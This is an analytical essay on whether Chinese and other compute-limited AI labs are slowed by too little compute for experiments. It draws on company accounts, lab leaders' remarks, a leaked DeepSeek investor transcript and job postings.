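Some methods help less as models grow, but for reasons that researchers can fix. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), starting with smaller random parameter values lowered loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. A lab with a long queue of experiments would probably have dropped the idea after that result. The researchers instead traced the decline to two parts of the architecture that masked the effect, changed them, and restored the gain. Finding the cause took more experiments on larger models, which are the hardest kind for a lab with few chips to run.

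### What small models cannot reveal

Small runs cannot show whether training will stay stable at full size. Problems such as Moonshot's exploding logits may appear only in larger models, and long runs on thousands of chips bring memory, networking and hardware failures that never occur on a single GPU. The Dwarkesh Podcast piece argues that much of the value of model research since 2019 came from preventing such breakdowns, which made it possible for labs to use more compute. An experiment that measures efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures almost none of that value.

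Small models also can't show how a change affects abilities they lack, because they score close to chance on hard benchmarks whatever the researchers do. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores on BoolQ, a reading test, became predictable only when they used nearly as much compute as the target model. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since a model that never solves a task earns no reward to learn from. Even on tests where small models score well, a change's effect can reverse in a larger model. DeepSeek's extra prediction task, for example, raised a small model's MMLU score but lowered a large one's.

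Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on H800s and settled two of its main design choices with small controlled runs. One series showed that spreading the model's parameters over more experts, with the same number active, kept lowering the loss. Another showed that doubling the number of attention heads improved loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Moonshot could calculate without any training that the extra heads would increase inference compute on long texts by 83%, so it left them out. The largest runs in the attention-head tests took 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 840 GPU-hours under the assumptions of the example above. The final run took over 3,000 times as much compute, by the six-FLOP rule and counting only active parameters. Moonshot needed the 53-billion-parameter model only for the stability problem.

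## What company accounts show about spending on experiments

The tests that Moonshot published for Kimi K2 took little compute compared with the final run, but a technical report leaves out most of what a lab tries. Company accounts include the cost of that unreported work, because a lab pays for its chips whether or not an experiment works. Outsiders can estimate spending on experiments by subtracting the probable cost of a company's final runs from its total spending on R&D compute. The remainder also includes the cost of chips that sat idle.

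### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. About $5 billion of this was for R&D, of which only around $500 million went to the final runs of released models.

The totals came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Press reports on the documents gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI amortized, or spread across several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research compute. With a four-year schedule, total R&D compute would be $7 billion, and the share spent on final runs would fall from about 10% to 7%. If only the $1 billion were counted, that share would be 12%.

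OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked in 2026, allow a rough check on estimates of its R&D compute spending. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) put the company's R&D expenses for 2024 at $7.81 billion, which would include researchers' pay. An R&D compute bill of $5 billion fits within that total. A bill of $7 billion would leave little for staff, although amortized costs may appear in a different year's accounts.

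Most of the $500 million is for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the training FLOP, so it multiplied the number of H100 chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price per chip ($1.50 to $3). The middle of each range gives about $390 million, the low ends $130 million, and the high ends $1.2 billion. Even at the highest figure, final runs would have been about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

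### MiniMax and Z.ai

In January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their listing documents disclosed what they had spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company had released. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the others by multiplication.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final-run share | Final runs | Everything else |
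|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu started with the FLOP in each final run and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

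The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The calculation uses the H800's 16-bit peak, or a higher peak if a developer said it had trained in a faster 8-bit number format. It assumes utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.

DeepSeek published the GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, so the formula can be tested on it. Pre-training the model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, mostly in the 8-bit format. With the middle of each range, the formula gives about 2.6 million GPU-hours and a cost of $5.6 million, while DeepSeek reported 2.664 million hours and about $5.3 million. The close match is partly luck, since the full ranges give costs from $2.6 million to $12 million.

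To handle this uncertainty, Denain and Wu ran a simulation that picked values from the ranges 50,000 times. Each time, it applied one utilization and one price to all of a company's models, because they reasoned that these depend mainly on the market and the period. A wrong guess therefore affects every model in the same direction and does not average out.

The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because so much of it is inference, which uses chips less efficiently. The article gives utilization for reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoint of the appendix's range is about a third of the main text's, so the same number of FLOP would cost about three times as much. The difference matters most for reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

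A company uses most of the compute for a model months before release, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, they matched spending from October 2024 through September 2025 with the models of calendar 2025. The choice of window can matter a lot when one model accounts for most of the spending. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 but released it in February 2025, so without the lag, the 2024 figures would exclude the model and most of the $500 million.

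MiniMax's estimate depends most on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. The company did not disclose enough to determine the model's training compute precisely, and the estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Denain and Wu thought this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's final-run share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, but the R&D total still includes video experiments. If video also used a third of R&D compute, the share for everything else would be about 18%.

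The totals are also uncertain. Z.ai's covers only fees to outside compute providers and omits hardware that the company owns, so its true final-run share is probably below 12.3%. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for those quarters plus the one before. Both figures come from the same listing documents, and they can't both be right unless they are based on different definitions of the spending. If MiniMax spent at the 2025 rate in the earlier quarter too, its total would be about $189 million and its final-run share about 17%. The breakdown also puts Z.ai's figure at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of the company's total for the half-year before.

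Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of FLOP is smaller than their share of spending. If experiments had half the utilization of final runs, final runs would account for about 18% of FLOP at OpenAI, 22% at Z.ai and 37% at MiniMax. Final runs would reach half of MiniMax's FLOP only if experiments had less than 30% of the final runs' utilization. Badly organized research could have utilization that low, but final runs probably account for a minority of FLOP at all three companies.

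### Why a large share does not reveal the value of one more experiment

Labs spend most of their R&D compute outside final runs, so they presumably expect to gain something from it. But that spending doesn't show how much a lab would lose by running fewer experiments. Suppose two labs each spend $90 million on experiments. In one, the first $60 million produces nearly all the findings that the lab uses. In the other, findings increase in proportion to spending. Their accounts would look identical, but if both cut their budgets by a third, the first lab would barely slow down, while the second would lose about a third of its findings.

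The accounts also can't show whether companies divide compute sensibly between experiments and larger final runs. Research teams may use chips simply because the company has already rented them, and spending outside the final runs includes the production of synthetic data, which is used to train released models.

Successful experiments can also raise their own share of spending by making final runs cheaper. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. If the experiments behind the new methods had cost $200 million, final training would drop from about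 half of total spending to about a tenth. The higher experiment share would reflect what the lab had already learned, and would be weak evidence of what further experiments would bring.

The same article contains more direct evidence that a shortage of experiment compute can slow a lab down. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled up GPT-5's post-training as far as it could before the release. Going further would have required more experiments than the company had compute or time for, or training data that it lacked. This is an outside judgment about OpenAI's reasons, and it leaves open which shortage mattered most. But it suggests that even a lab with billions of dollars for R&D compute can be unable to run enough experiments before a deadline.

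### The final-run share as a test of catching up

A lab at the frontier has to try many approaches to find the few that work. A follower can copy what worked, or just learn that something is possible, so it should need fewer experiments for a final run of the same size. If the leader spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on the final run, the run accounts for 10% of the total. A follower that can skip two-thirds of the experiments spends $30 million on the rest, so the same run accounts for 25% of its total.

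MiniMax, at 22.6%, fits this prediction. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic accused the company of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%, and counting its own hardware would bring the two closer. Denain and Wu consider three uncertain data points too few to support or reject the idea.

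The test would be hard to interpret even with more data, because a shortage of chips can produce the same result as copying. A lab with little compute that tries to keep up in model size has to put more of its compute into the final run, whether or not it can copy the results of the experiments it skips. MiniMax's high share could mean that it needed few experiments, which would weaken the claim that experiment compute limits the lab, or that it lacked the compute to run enough of them, which would support the claim.

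Copying can also leave the share unchanged. A lab that saves $60 million by following others may spend it on testing its own ideas, or on adapting borrowed methods to its own data and hardware. Z.ai may have done so, or it may have copied little. Readers could tell which only if the accounts listed experiments that repeat known results separately from those that test new ideas.

### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024

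OpenAI's R&D compute spending has grown quickly, though estimates for 2025 differ. Early press reports suggested about $9 billion. According to accounts Zitron obtained, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion that year for R&D and $6.05 billion for costs tied to revenue. Zitron believes the R&D payments were mostly for training, which here would include experiments. OpenAI also rented chips from other companies, so its full R&D compute bill may have been higher, but it can't have exceeded the $19.18 billion the company recorded for all R&D, including staff. The Financial Times confirmed OpenAI's total spending of $34 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

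Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, whereas the Microsoft payments suggest that R&D took nearly two-thirds. Both are plausible, since payments to one supplier may be split differently from OpenAI's compute as a whole. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If R&D's share stays between half and two-thirds, OpenAI will spend $25 billion to $33 billion on R&D compute. The 9.6% figure for final runs applies only to 2024. That share probably fell in 2025, because R&D spending about doubled and the final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5.

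On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave much better figures than outsiders had before. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The filing separates research from serving customers, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the money went to R&D and an estimated share of less than a third to serving customers. R&D compute therefore cost at least $4.5 billion in six months, and about $6 billion or more if it made up everything besides serving customers. Press reports had put R&D compute at $4.1 billion for all of 2025. The R&D figure combines final training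 runs with experiments, so extending Denain and Wu's comparison to Anthropic would require a separate estimate of what its released models cost to train.

An amended filing in November added figures for the third quarter, when Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). With revenue of $17 billion, that is about $9.9 billion, more than in the whole first half. But *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that $5 billion of it paid for short-term capacity at prices well above those in Anthropic's long-term contracts. The amount of computing therefore rose less than its cost.

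Strauss and O'Reilly also point out that Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its costs are largely fixed before it knows how many customers it has to serve. If demand falls short of the forecast, researchers can use the spare chips, and R&D's share rises without anyone deciding to give research more. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens because the filing doesn't show how much of the contracted capacity is in use.

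### How far apart the budgets are

In Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and 41 times as much on everything else. Compared with Z.ai, it spent 18 times as much on final runs and 24 times as much on everything else. The gap in experiments is therefore wider than the gap in final runs, as one would expect if labs with few chips protect their final runs. For MiniMax, however, much of the difference depends on the uncertain cost of Hailuo 02. The periods compared also make the Chinese companies' spending look closer to OpenAI's than it was, because OpenAI's spending continued to grow through 2025. At their 2025 rates, MiniMax would spend about $190 million a year on R&D compute and Z.ai about $370 million. OpenAI paid Microsoft 56 times MiniMax's figure and 29 times Z.ai's for R&D that year.

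These ratios may understate the gap in computing. OpenAI's total compute spending rose about two and a half times from 2024 to 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled, from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Newer chips evidently provided more computing per dollar. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind at 1.6 million and Anthropic at 1.2 million, though the ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind largely overlap.

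Even the smaller budgets are large. At $2 an hour, MiniMax's $109 million would rent about 55 million GPU-hours, or 6,200 chips for a year. The large lab in the worked example above used about 9 million GPU-hours for all its small tests, medium tests and rehearsals. MiniMax could have paid for that program six times, Z.ai ten times, and OpenAI about 250 times. A lab in MiniMax's position can therefore test ideas on models well beyond the smallest sizes, though it has to split those tests between language and video. It would have much more trouble repeating near-full-size rehearsals for a model as large as the largest American ones.

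Epoch AI's spending breakdown also shows how much of each company's compute went to serving users.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

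Serving users can't have taken much compute away from research at Z.ai in early 2025, when inference made up only 5% of this spending. Shutting down its products and moving all that money to R&D would have increased Z.ai's research budget by only about 5%. The same change would have increased MiniMax's by about 27%. These figures predate the growth in usage of both companies' models, so they don't rule out a larger effect on research in 2026.

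The accounts do less to rule out a shortage of capital. MiniMax spent nearly three times its revenue on R&D compute and Z.ai almost seven times, so both depended on investors. Each also spent at least two and a half times as much on R&D compute as on staff. MiniMax rented all of its R&D compute from cloud providers, but its accounts don't show whether it could have rented more at the same price. The same spending could result from running out of money or from finding no more chips to rent.

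## What researchers at Chinese labs say holds them back

Several people at Chinese labs have spoken since 2024 about what limits their research. Most describe a shortage of chips, but they disagree about what the shortage prevents, and some put more weight on research culture.

| Speaker | When | What the speaker says is short | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024 | Advanced chips for DeepSeek, confidence for China as a whole | Chips in general, research culture |
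| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | January 2026 | Chips left over after delivery work | Probably inference |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | January 2026 | People who take risky bets | Research culture |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | January 2026 | Time and freedom for original work | Research culture |
| Liang Wenfeng (leaked transcript) | May 2026 | Chips for very large models and for the research before them | Run size and experiments |
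| Unnamed researchers at several labs | Spring 2026 | Nvidia chips | Chips in general |

### The AGI-Next summit

On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. ChinaTalk published an English translation, cut to about half the length of the Chinese transcript. During a panel, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely the world's leading AI company was to be Chinese in three to five years.

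Lin said 20%, and called that very optimistic. He said that the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, and that companies such as OpenAI put a huge amount of it into next-generation research. But at Alibaba, he said, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

If "delivery" means running models for customers, Lin was describing a shortage caused by inference. His team serves Alibaba Cloud's customers, whose needs he called very diverse. But "delivery" could also include training models that the team has promised, in which case final training runs use some of the chips too. Either way, research gets the remaining chips, so Lin's account supports the view that his team has too little experiment compute. It does not show that more chips would fix this, because a lab whose customer demand grew as fast as its chip supply would have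 the same problem. It also does not describe every Chinese lab, since Z.ai and MiniMax spent far less on inference than on R&D compute in 2025.

Lin also saw an advantage in having few chips. He said "the rich waste GPUs" by training many things that turn out not to be useful, while a lab with few chips has to design its algorithms and infrastructure together to get more out of each one. If he is right, a lab with ten times as many chips runs fewer than ten times as many useful experiments. But some of this apparent waste is a normal part of research, because some ideas fail when tested.

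Scarcity also doesn't guarantee that a company will find these savings. In 2021, Alibaba's chip team asked Lin whether models would still be transformers in three years, because it needed that long to bring out a new chip. Lin replied that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The two sides barely understood each other's work, and they missed the chance to design a model and a chip together. Lin said he deeply regretted not pushing harder.

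Yao, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent, was more optimistic than Lin. He said if compute became the bottleneck, the main obstacles would be software and chip production, especially the lithography machines that print circuits. But he gave more weight to researchers' attitudes. Chinese researchers could master a method such as pre-training within months once someone had proved it worked, he said, but few wanted to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knew whether success was possible. He thought much of this difference might fade with time, since OpenAI had started on these problems in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023. He also criticized Chinese labs for caring too much about leaderboards, and praised DeepSeek for caring less.

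Yao's explanation weakens the claim about experiment compute, because more chips alone would not make researchers bolder. But the shortage of chips may cause some of the caution Yao described, since a lab that can run only a few large experiments has good reason to choose ideas that others have already shown to work.

Tang, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned that the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening". He said that most American models were closed, and that success with open models led Chinese labs to overestimate their position. He didn't blame compute for the gap. He said China needed to give talented risk-takers more time for real innovation, and mentioned Lin's delivery work as an example of what got in the way. Tang evidently saw that work as a burden on people as well as on chips. He also doubted that scaling alone would be worth its cost, since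 a company could spend one or two billion and get very little in return.

Tang had organized the summit, and Zhipu had just listed its shares, so he had a commercial reason to sound confident. That makes his remark about a widening gap more credible. But Tang also suggested that the government could improve conditions for researchers, and Li ended the panel by calling for more capital and compute for the industry. Because they wanted more support, both speakers had a reason to emphasize what they lacked.

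### Liang's 2024 interview

In July 2024, a Chinese business outlet published an interview with Liang, which ChinaTalk later translated. Liang named chip bans as DeepSeek's problem, and also estimated how much extra compute Chinese labs needed because of weaker methods. He said even the best of them might need twice as much compute as the world's leaders because of differences in model structure and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, for a total of four times as much. DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps through research. Closing them completely would help as much as having four times as many chips.

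Liang sounded more like Yao when he spoke about China as a whole. He said the country lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organize talented people for innovation, and that capital was not the problem. If more investment always meant more innovation, he argued, big companies would already have monopolized innovation.

Liang's example was multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that cut the memory a model needs for attention to 5–13% of the usual amount. It began as one young researcher's idea, and a team then spent months making it work. Liang didn't say whether the team had to wait for chips, so the work may have taken months because experiment compute was short or just because turning an idea into a working method is normally difficult.

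### How the 2026 transcript became public

Two years later, Liang reportedly put far more weight on compute when he spoke to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The online meeting was held on May 20, 2026, and lasted nearly four hours, according to an introduction to an English transcript quoted in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) reported that a transcript leaked on July 23. The text fits the May date, since Liang says he expects DeepSeek's next release around the end of June.

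Neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the record when Zhang reported on it for the news outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Several versions circulated. Sinocism (2026) published a machine translation of a Chinese version that its compilers had lightly edited. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) contains selected answers in English, with a warning that the translation may have errors and omissions. Linas used an English transcription of the audio, checked against the full Chinese text.

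The full Chinese text is the best guide to Liang's wording, though it has obvious transcription errors. It also matches what DeepSeek had said about its finances. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek sets prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months, which he equates with a roughly sixfold profit. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that in February 2025 DeepSeek published a profit margin of 545%, which is close to Liang's figure. A forger could have known that number, but Liang's reaction also suggests that the leak was real. He was reportedly so angry that he paused a new funding round and postponed plans to list the company's shares.

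### What Liang reportedly told investors

According to Zhang, Liang said that all the differences in talent, models and applications "can be attributed to differences in computing power resources". The Chinese wording is more tentative, closer to saying that one could see the differences that way. In the Chinese text, Liang also says that researchers at Chinese labs get fewer chances to run experiments because the labs have less compute, and so Chinese talent as a whole lags behind America's.

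The usual argument about experiment compute is that researchers need it to test ideas. Liang's explanation adds that running experiments also trains researchers. If a shortage of chips has left them with less experience, new chips would speed up a lab only gradually, as its staff learned from using them. Part of the talent gap would also come from the lack of compute, so it would be misleading to treat talent and compute as separate explanations for slow research.

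Zhang reported that DeepSeek had compute equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of it delivered in the previous two months. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek trailed the leading US companies by 12 to 18 months while using about a twentieth of their compute. Both comparisons are rough. In the Chinese text, Liang gives the lag as 6 to 12 months, 12 to 18 months and two years within a few sentences. 20,000 chips would be about one eighty-fifth of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The figure of a twentieth may refer to the compute used to develop comparable models, or it may just be a round number. Lin's range of 10 to 100 times includes both ratios.

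Liang put the largest US models at about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. The US figure must be an estimate, since US labs don't publish the sizes of their leading models. He said training a model that large would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting any chips used for research. DeepSeek couldn't afford it even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) it had just raised.

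Taken alone, those remarks describe a limit on single training runs, which is what the US export controls were meant to create. But Liang also says in the transcript that DeepSeek could force such a run through if it insisted, though it couldn't do enough research beforehand.

A rough calculation shows how both statements could be true. If DeepSeek trained a model with 800 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as it used for DeepSeek-V3, the run would take about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. At 30% utilization, 20,000 H800s would need more than nine months to finish it. DeepSeek would have no chips for experiments or users in that time, and a serious design mistake could waste most of a year. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on the same data would occupy the chips for less than 18 days.

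Liang planned to stay at the smaller size for now. He said that DeepSeek still had many experiments to do with models of tens of billions of active parameters, and that the chips due in the following months would only be enough for more of those. He hoped to start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026, but called that timing optimistic. It makes sense for a lab to put new chips into research first if it is limited by experiment compute, but also if it can't get enough chips for a bigger model, so we can't tell from the plan which shortage matters more.

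In the transcript, Liang said he wanted to turn the new funds into chips as quickly as he could and would be delighted to spend them all within six months. He didn't expect to manage it, because chips were hard to find at a reasonable price. He said that spending 20 billion yuan within the year would be an excellent result for the purchasing department. After the funding round, DeepSeek was therefore limited more by the supply of chips than by capital, though Liang also said that Chinese labs in general invest less than American ones. Inference seems to have been a smaller worry than at Alibaba, since Liang thought that demand, rather than compute, would limit DeepSeek's sales to business customers.

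Earlier in the meeting, Liang says that keeping the team together is DeepSeek's only real challenge, that it lacks neither money nor resources, and that other problems could at most delay its success. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that compute explains every difference. He may have meant that DeepSeek's success depends on its people and that a shortage of chips would only delay it, in which case compute would still limit the speed of research.

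He also describes a data bottleneck. In The Low Down's translation, he says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labeling data, and that progress at this stage depends mainly on this work. He first blames the cost of labeling, but later says that high-quality data is limited by time, which neither money nor chips would fix. If so, more experiment compute would not immediately free those researchers to test new ideas.

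An investor asked how DeepSeek divided its resources between unsolved problems, such as continual learning, and more certain goals. Liang answered that free exploration "doesn't burn cards" because it mainly needs ideas, and compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can try. In the Chinese text, he also says that tuning models, releasing them and running experiments on their efficiency do need resources. The translation quoted here leaves this out, which makes him seem to say that research hardly needs compute at all. Liang was distinguishing between coming up with an idea and proving that it works in a real model. By this account, a lab with few chips could have plenty of ideas but still be slow to confirm them.

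Liang had reasons to stress chips to this audience, since doing so flattered his staff and gave the investors' money an obvious purpose. But he also told the investors that their money couldn't pay for a model as large as the largest US ones, which he had little reason to exaggerate when raising money. He wasn't trying to change US policy either, since the moderator had asked the investors not to pass on sensitive figures such as chip counts. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said that DeepSeek could acquire some "noncompliant chips", a remark he would hardly have made in public. The meeting took place months before the delays at Chinese labs in late 2026, so he was not making excuses for those delays.

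### Visits to the labs in spring 2026

Shortly before that meeting, a group of American and British writers and researchers toured China's AI labs. One of them, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, described "Desperation for more Nvidia chips" in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. He wrote that a lack of these chips limited everyone's progress and that the labs would obviously buy more if they could. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* also concludes that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. The two reports are not separate confirmations, because their authors traveled together and heard many of the same people.

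Lambert didn't say whether the labs lacked chips for experiments or for large training runs. He found that the labs spoke well of Huawei's chips and other alternatives for inference, but treated Nvidia's as the standard for training. A lab that switches to domestic chips to serve its users can use more of its Nvidia chips for research, which would ease the problem Lin described.

Kevin Xu, who was on the same trip, wrote in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that some labs told the visitors they divided their chips 3:1:1 between research, pre-training and post-training. Others said they gave about half of their compute to research. Xu thought this made sense for labs with enough compute for only a few large runs, because small experiments improve the odds that a large run succeeds.

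Under the 3:1:1 split, research gets 60% of the chips. Pre-training and post-training get the other 40%, far more than the share of spending that Denain and Wu estimated went to final runs at Z.ai (12%) or MiniMax (23%). But the pre-training and post-training teams probably use some of their chips for trials, so final runs may take much less than 40%. The split also leaves nothing for inference, which suggests that the labs were counting only R&D compute. It shows that these labs have chosen to protect research even with few chips, but not how much faster they would work with more.

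The visitors also told one lab roughly how many GPUs OpenAI has per researcher, and Xu wrote that their hosts were astonished. He added that American researchers complain about a lack of compute too. Researchers anywhere can think of more experiments than their chips can run, so complaints alone are weak evidence that a shortage is unusually harmful.

Lambert also reported that training data from Chinese suppliers was relatively poor, so researchers spent much of their time building environments for reinforcement learning themselves, while leading American labs could buy them. Some technical leaders doubted that China would soon develop a more original research culture, because that would require changes to education and incentives. But Lambert thought that Chinese researchers were more willing to do unglamorous work and to drop their own ideas for the good of the final model. That would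 help a lab catch up by using methods already proved elsewhere, even if it ran fewer experiments.

The visitors relied on what their hosts chose to tell them. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs commented under Lambert's article that there was real tribalism between Chinese labs, and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. Xu didn't attribute remarks to particular labs, so readers can't compare them with a company's accounts. His group also avoided challenging its hosts about smuggled chips, and a lab that had some could have understated its supply.

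### What job postings add

Companies write job postings to fill positions, so they have less reason to exaggerate a shortage in them than a founder has in a speech. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up inference with Nvidia's software, and in another posting preferred people who knew Huawei's and Cambricon's chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot were hiring people to work on data centers, and Moonshot also wanted someone to buy cloud computing.

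Wu and colleagues guessed that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. They noted that Z.ai had trained an image model entirely on domestic chips, but it had only 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the largest models at these labs. Their guess agrees with what Lambert heard. If domestic chips can also handle small training runs, labs could use them for early tests and save their Nvidia chips for larger experiments.

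The Chinese companies' postings asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at US labs. Part of this gap arises because the study counted postings with no stated requirement as zero. Among postings that gave a figure, the averages were 3.4 years for the Chinese companies and 5.5 for the US labs. Hiring beginners may be a choice, since labs told Xu that they valued fresh minds over experience in such a new field. But if Liang is right that researchers learn by running experiments, a shortage of chips should hurt inexperienced staff more than experienced staff.

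Job postings confirm that Chinese labs want more compute and are looking for alternatives to Nvidia, but they can't show how many chips a company has or how it divides them. A lab with plenty of chips also wants engineers who can make them run faster, and every growing AI company needs data centers. The postings would probably look much the same whether experiments, large training runs or inference were the main problem.

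### Few researchers talk about experiments directly

Liang has come closest to saying that a shortage of experiments slows research. In 2023, he told Yu that research required many experiments and comparisons, and in the leaked transcript he describes too little research before a large run and too little practice for researchers. Lin gave a small example in explaining why his team tested ideas on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The moderator at AGI-Next made the argument most plainly, saying that people with more GPUs could run more experiments, one of which might suddenly lead to a breakthrough.

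None of the researchers described a queue for chips, said how many ablations their lab had canceled, or named a promising method the lab had dropped because it couldn't run the tests. Such details would be much better evidence than a general complaint about chips. But labs have good reason to keep them private, since a list of untested ideas would help competitors.

DeepSeek may have changed how staff get access to its chips, though it has disclosed little about this. In 2024, Liang said anyone with an idea could use the training cluster at any time without approval, and management assigned more resources once an idea showed promise. In the 2026 transcript, he says staff can spend about half their time on projects they choose if the company has enough compute to support them. People whose projects need little or no compute don't have to coordinate with anyone, which implies that others do.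 Scarcer chips could explain the difference, as could a larger staff or a more careful description of the same rule.

The people most affected by the shortage may work outside these labs. Xu found that many of the labs' researchers were doctoral students on internships of a year or two. They had full access to compute at the labs, but their universities had too few chips for them to develop their ideas. Tang had been more hopeful in January, saying that many universities now had a lot of GPUs and might be only tenfold behind industry, down from ten-thousandfold. Even so, a student who moves from a university to DeepSeek or Moonshot may be able to run far more experiments than before, and would have little reason to complain about waiting. Most of the named speakers are founders or technical leads, who decide how to divide the chips and are less likely to wait for them.

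## How much compute published innovations needed

None of the researchers quoted above said how much compute it takes to develop a new method, but published papers often list the models trained for the research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, used these details to estimate the compute behind 36 innovations. The study is the strongest evidence against the claim that a lack of experiments slows labs with few chips. Barnett concluded that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably have enough hardware already. Barnett supports limits on AI development and so had little reason to want this result.

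### How the catalog measures compute

Barnett cataloged the pre-training methods used in two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and in the three earlier models they build on. The catalog includes these methods regardless of how often other researchers cite them. For each method, Barnett estimated the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper, including ablations, and added up the estimates. Where possible, the catalog also gives the hardware capacity, the combined peak speed of the chips.

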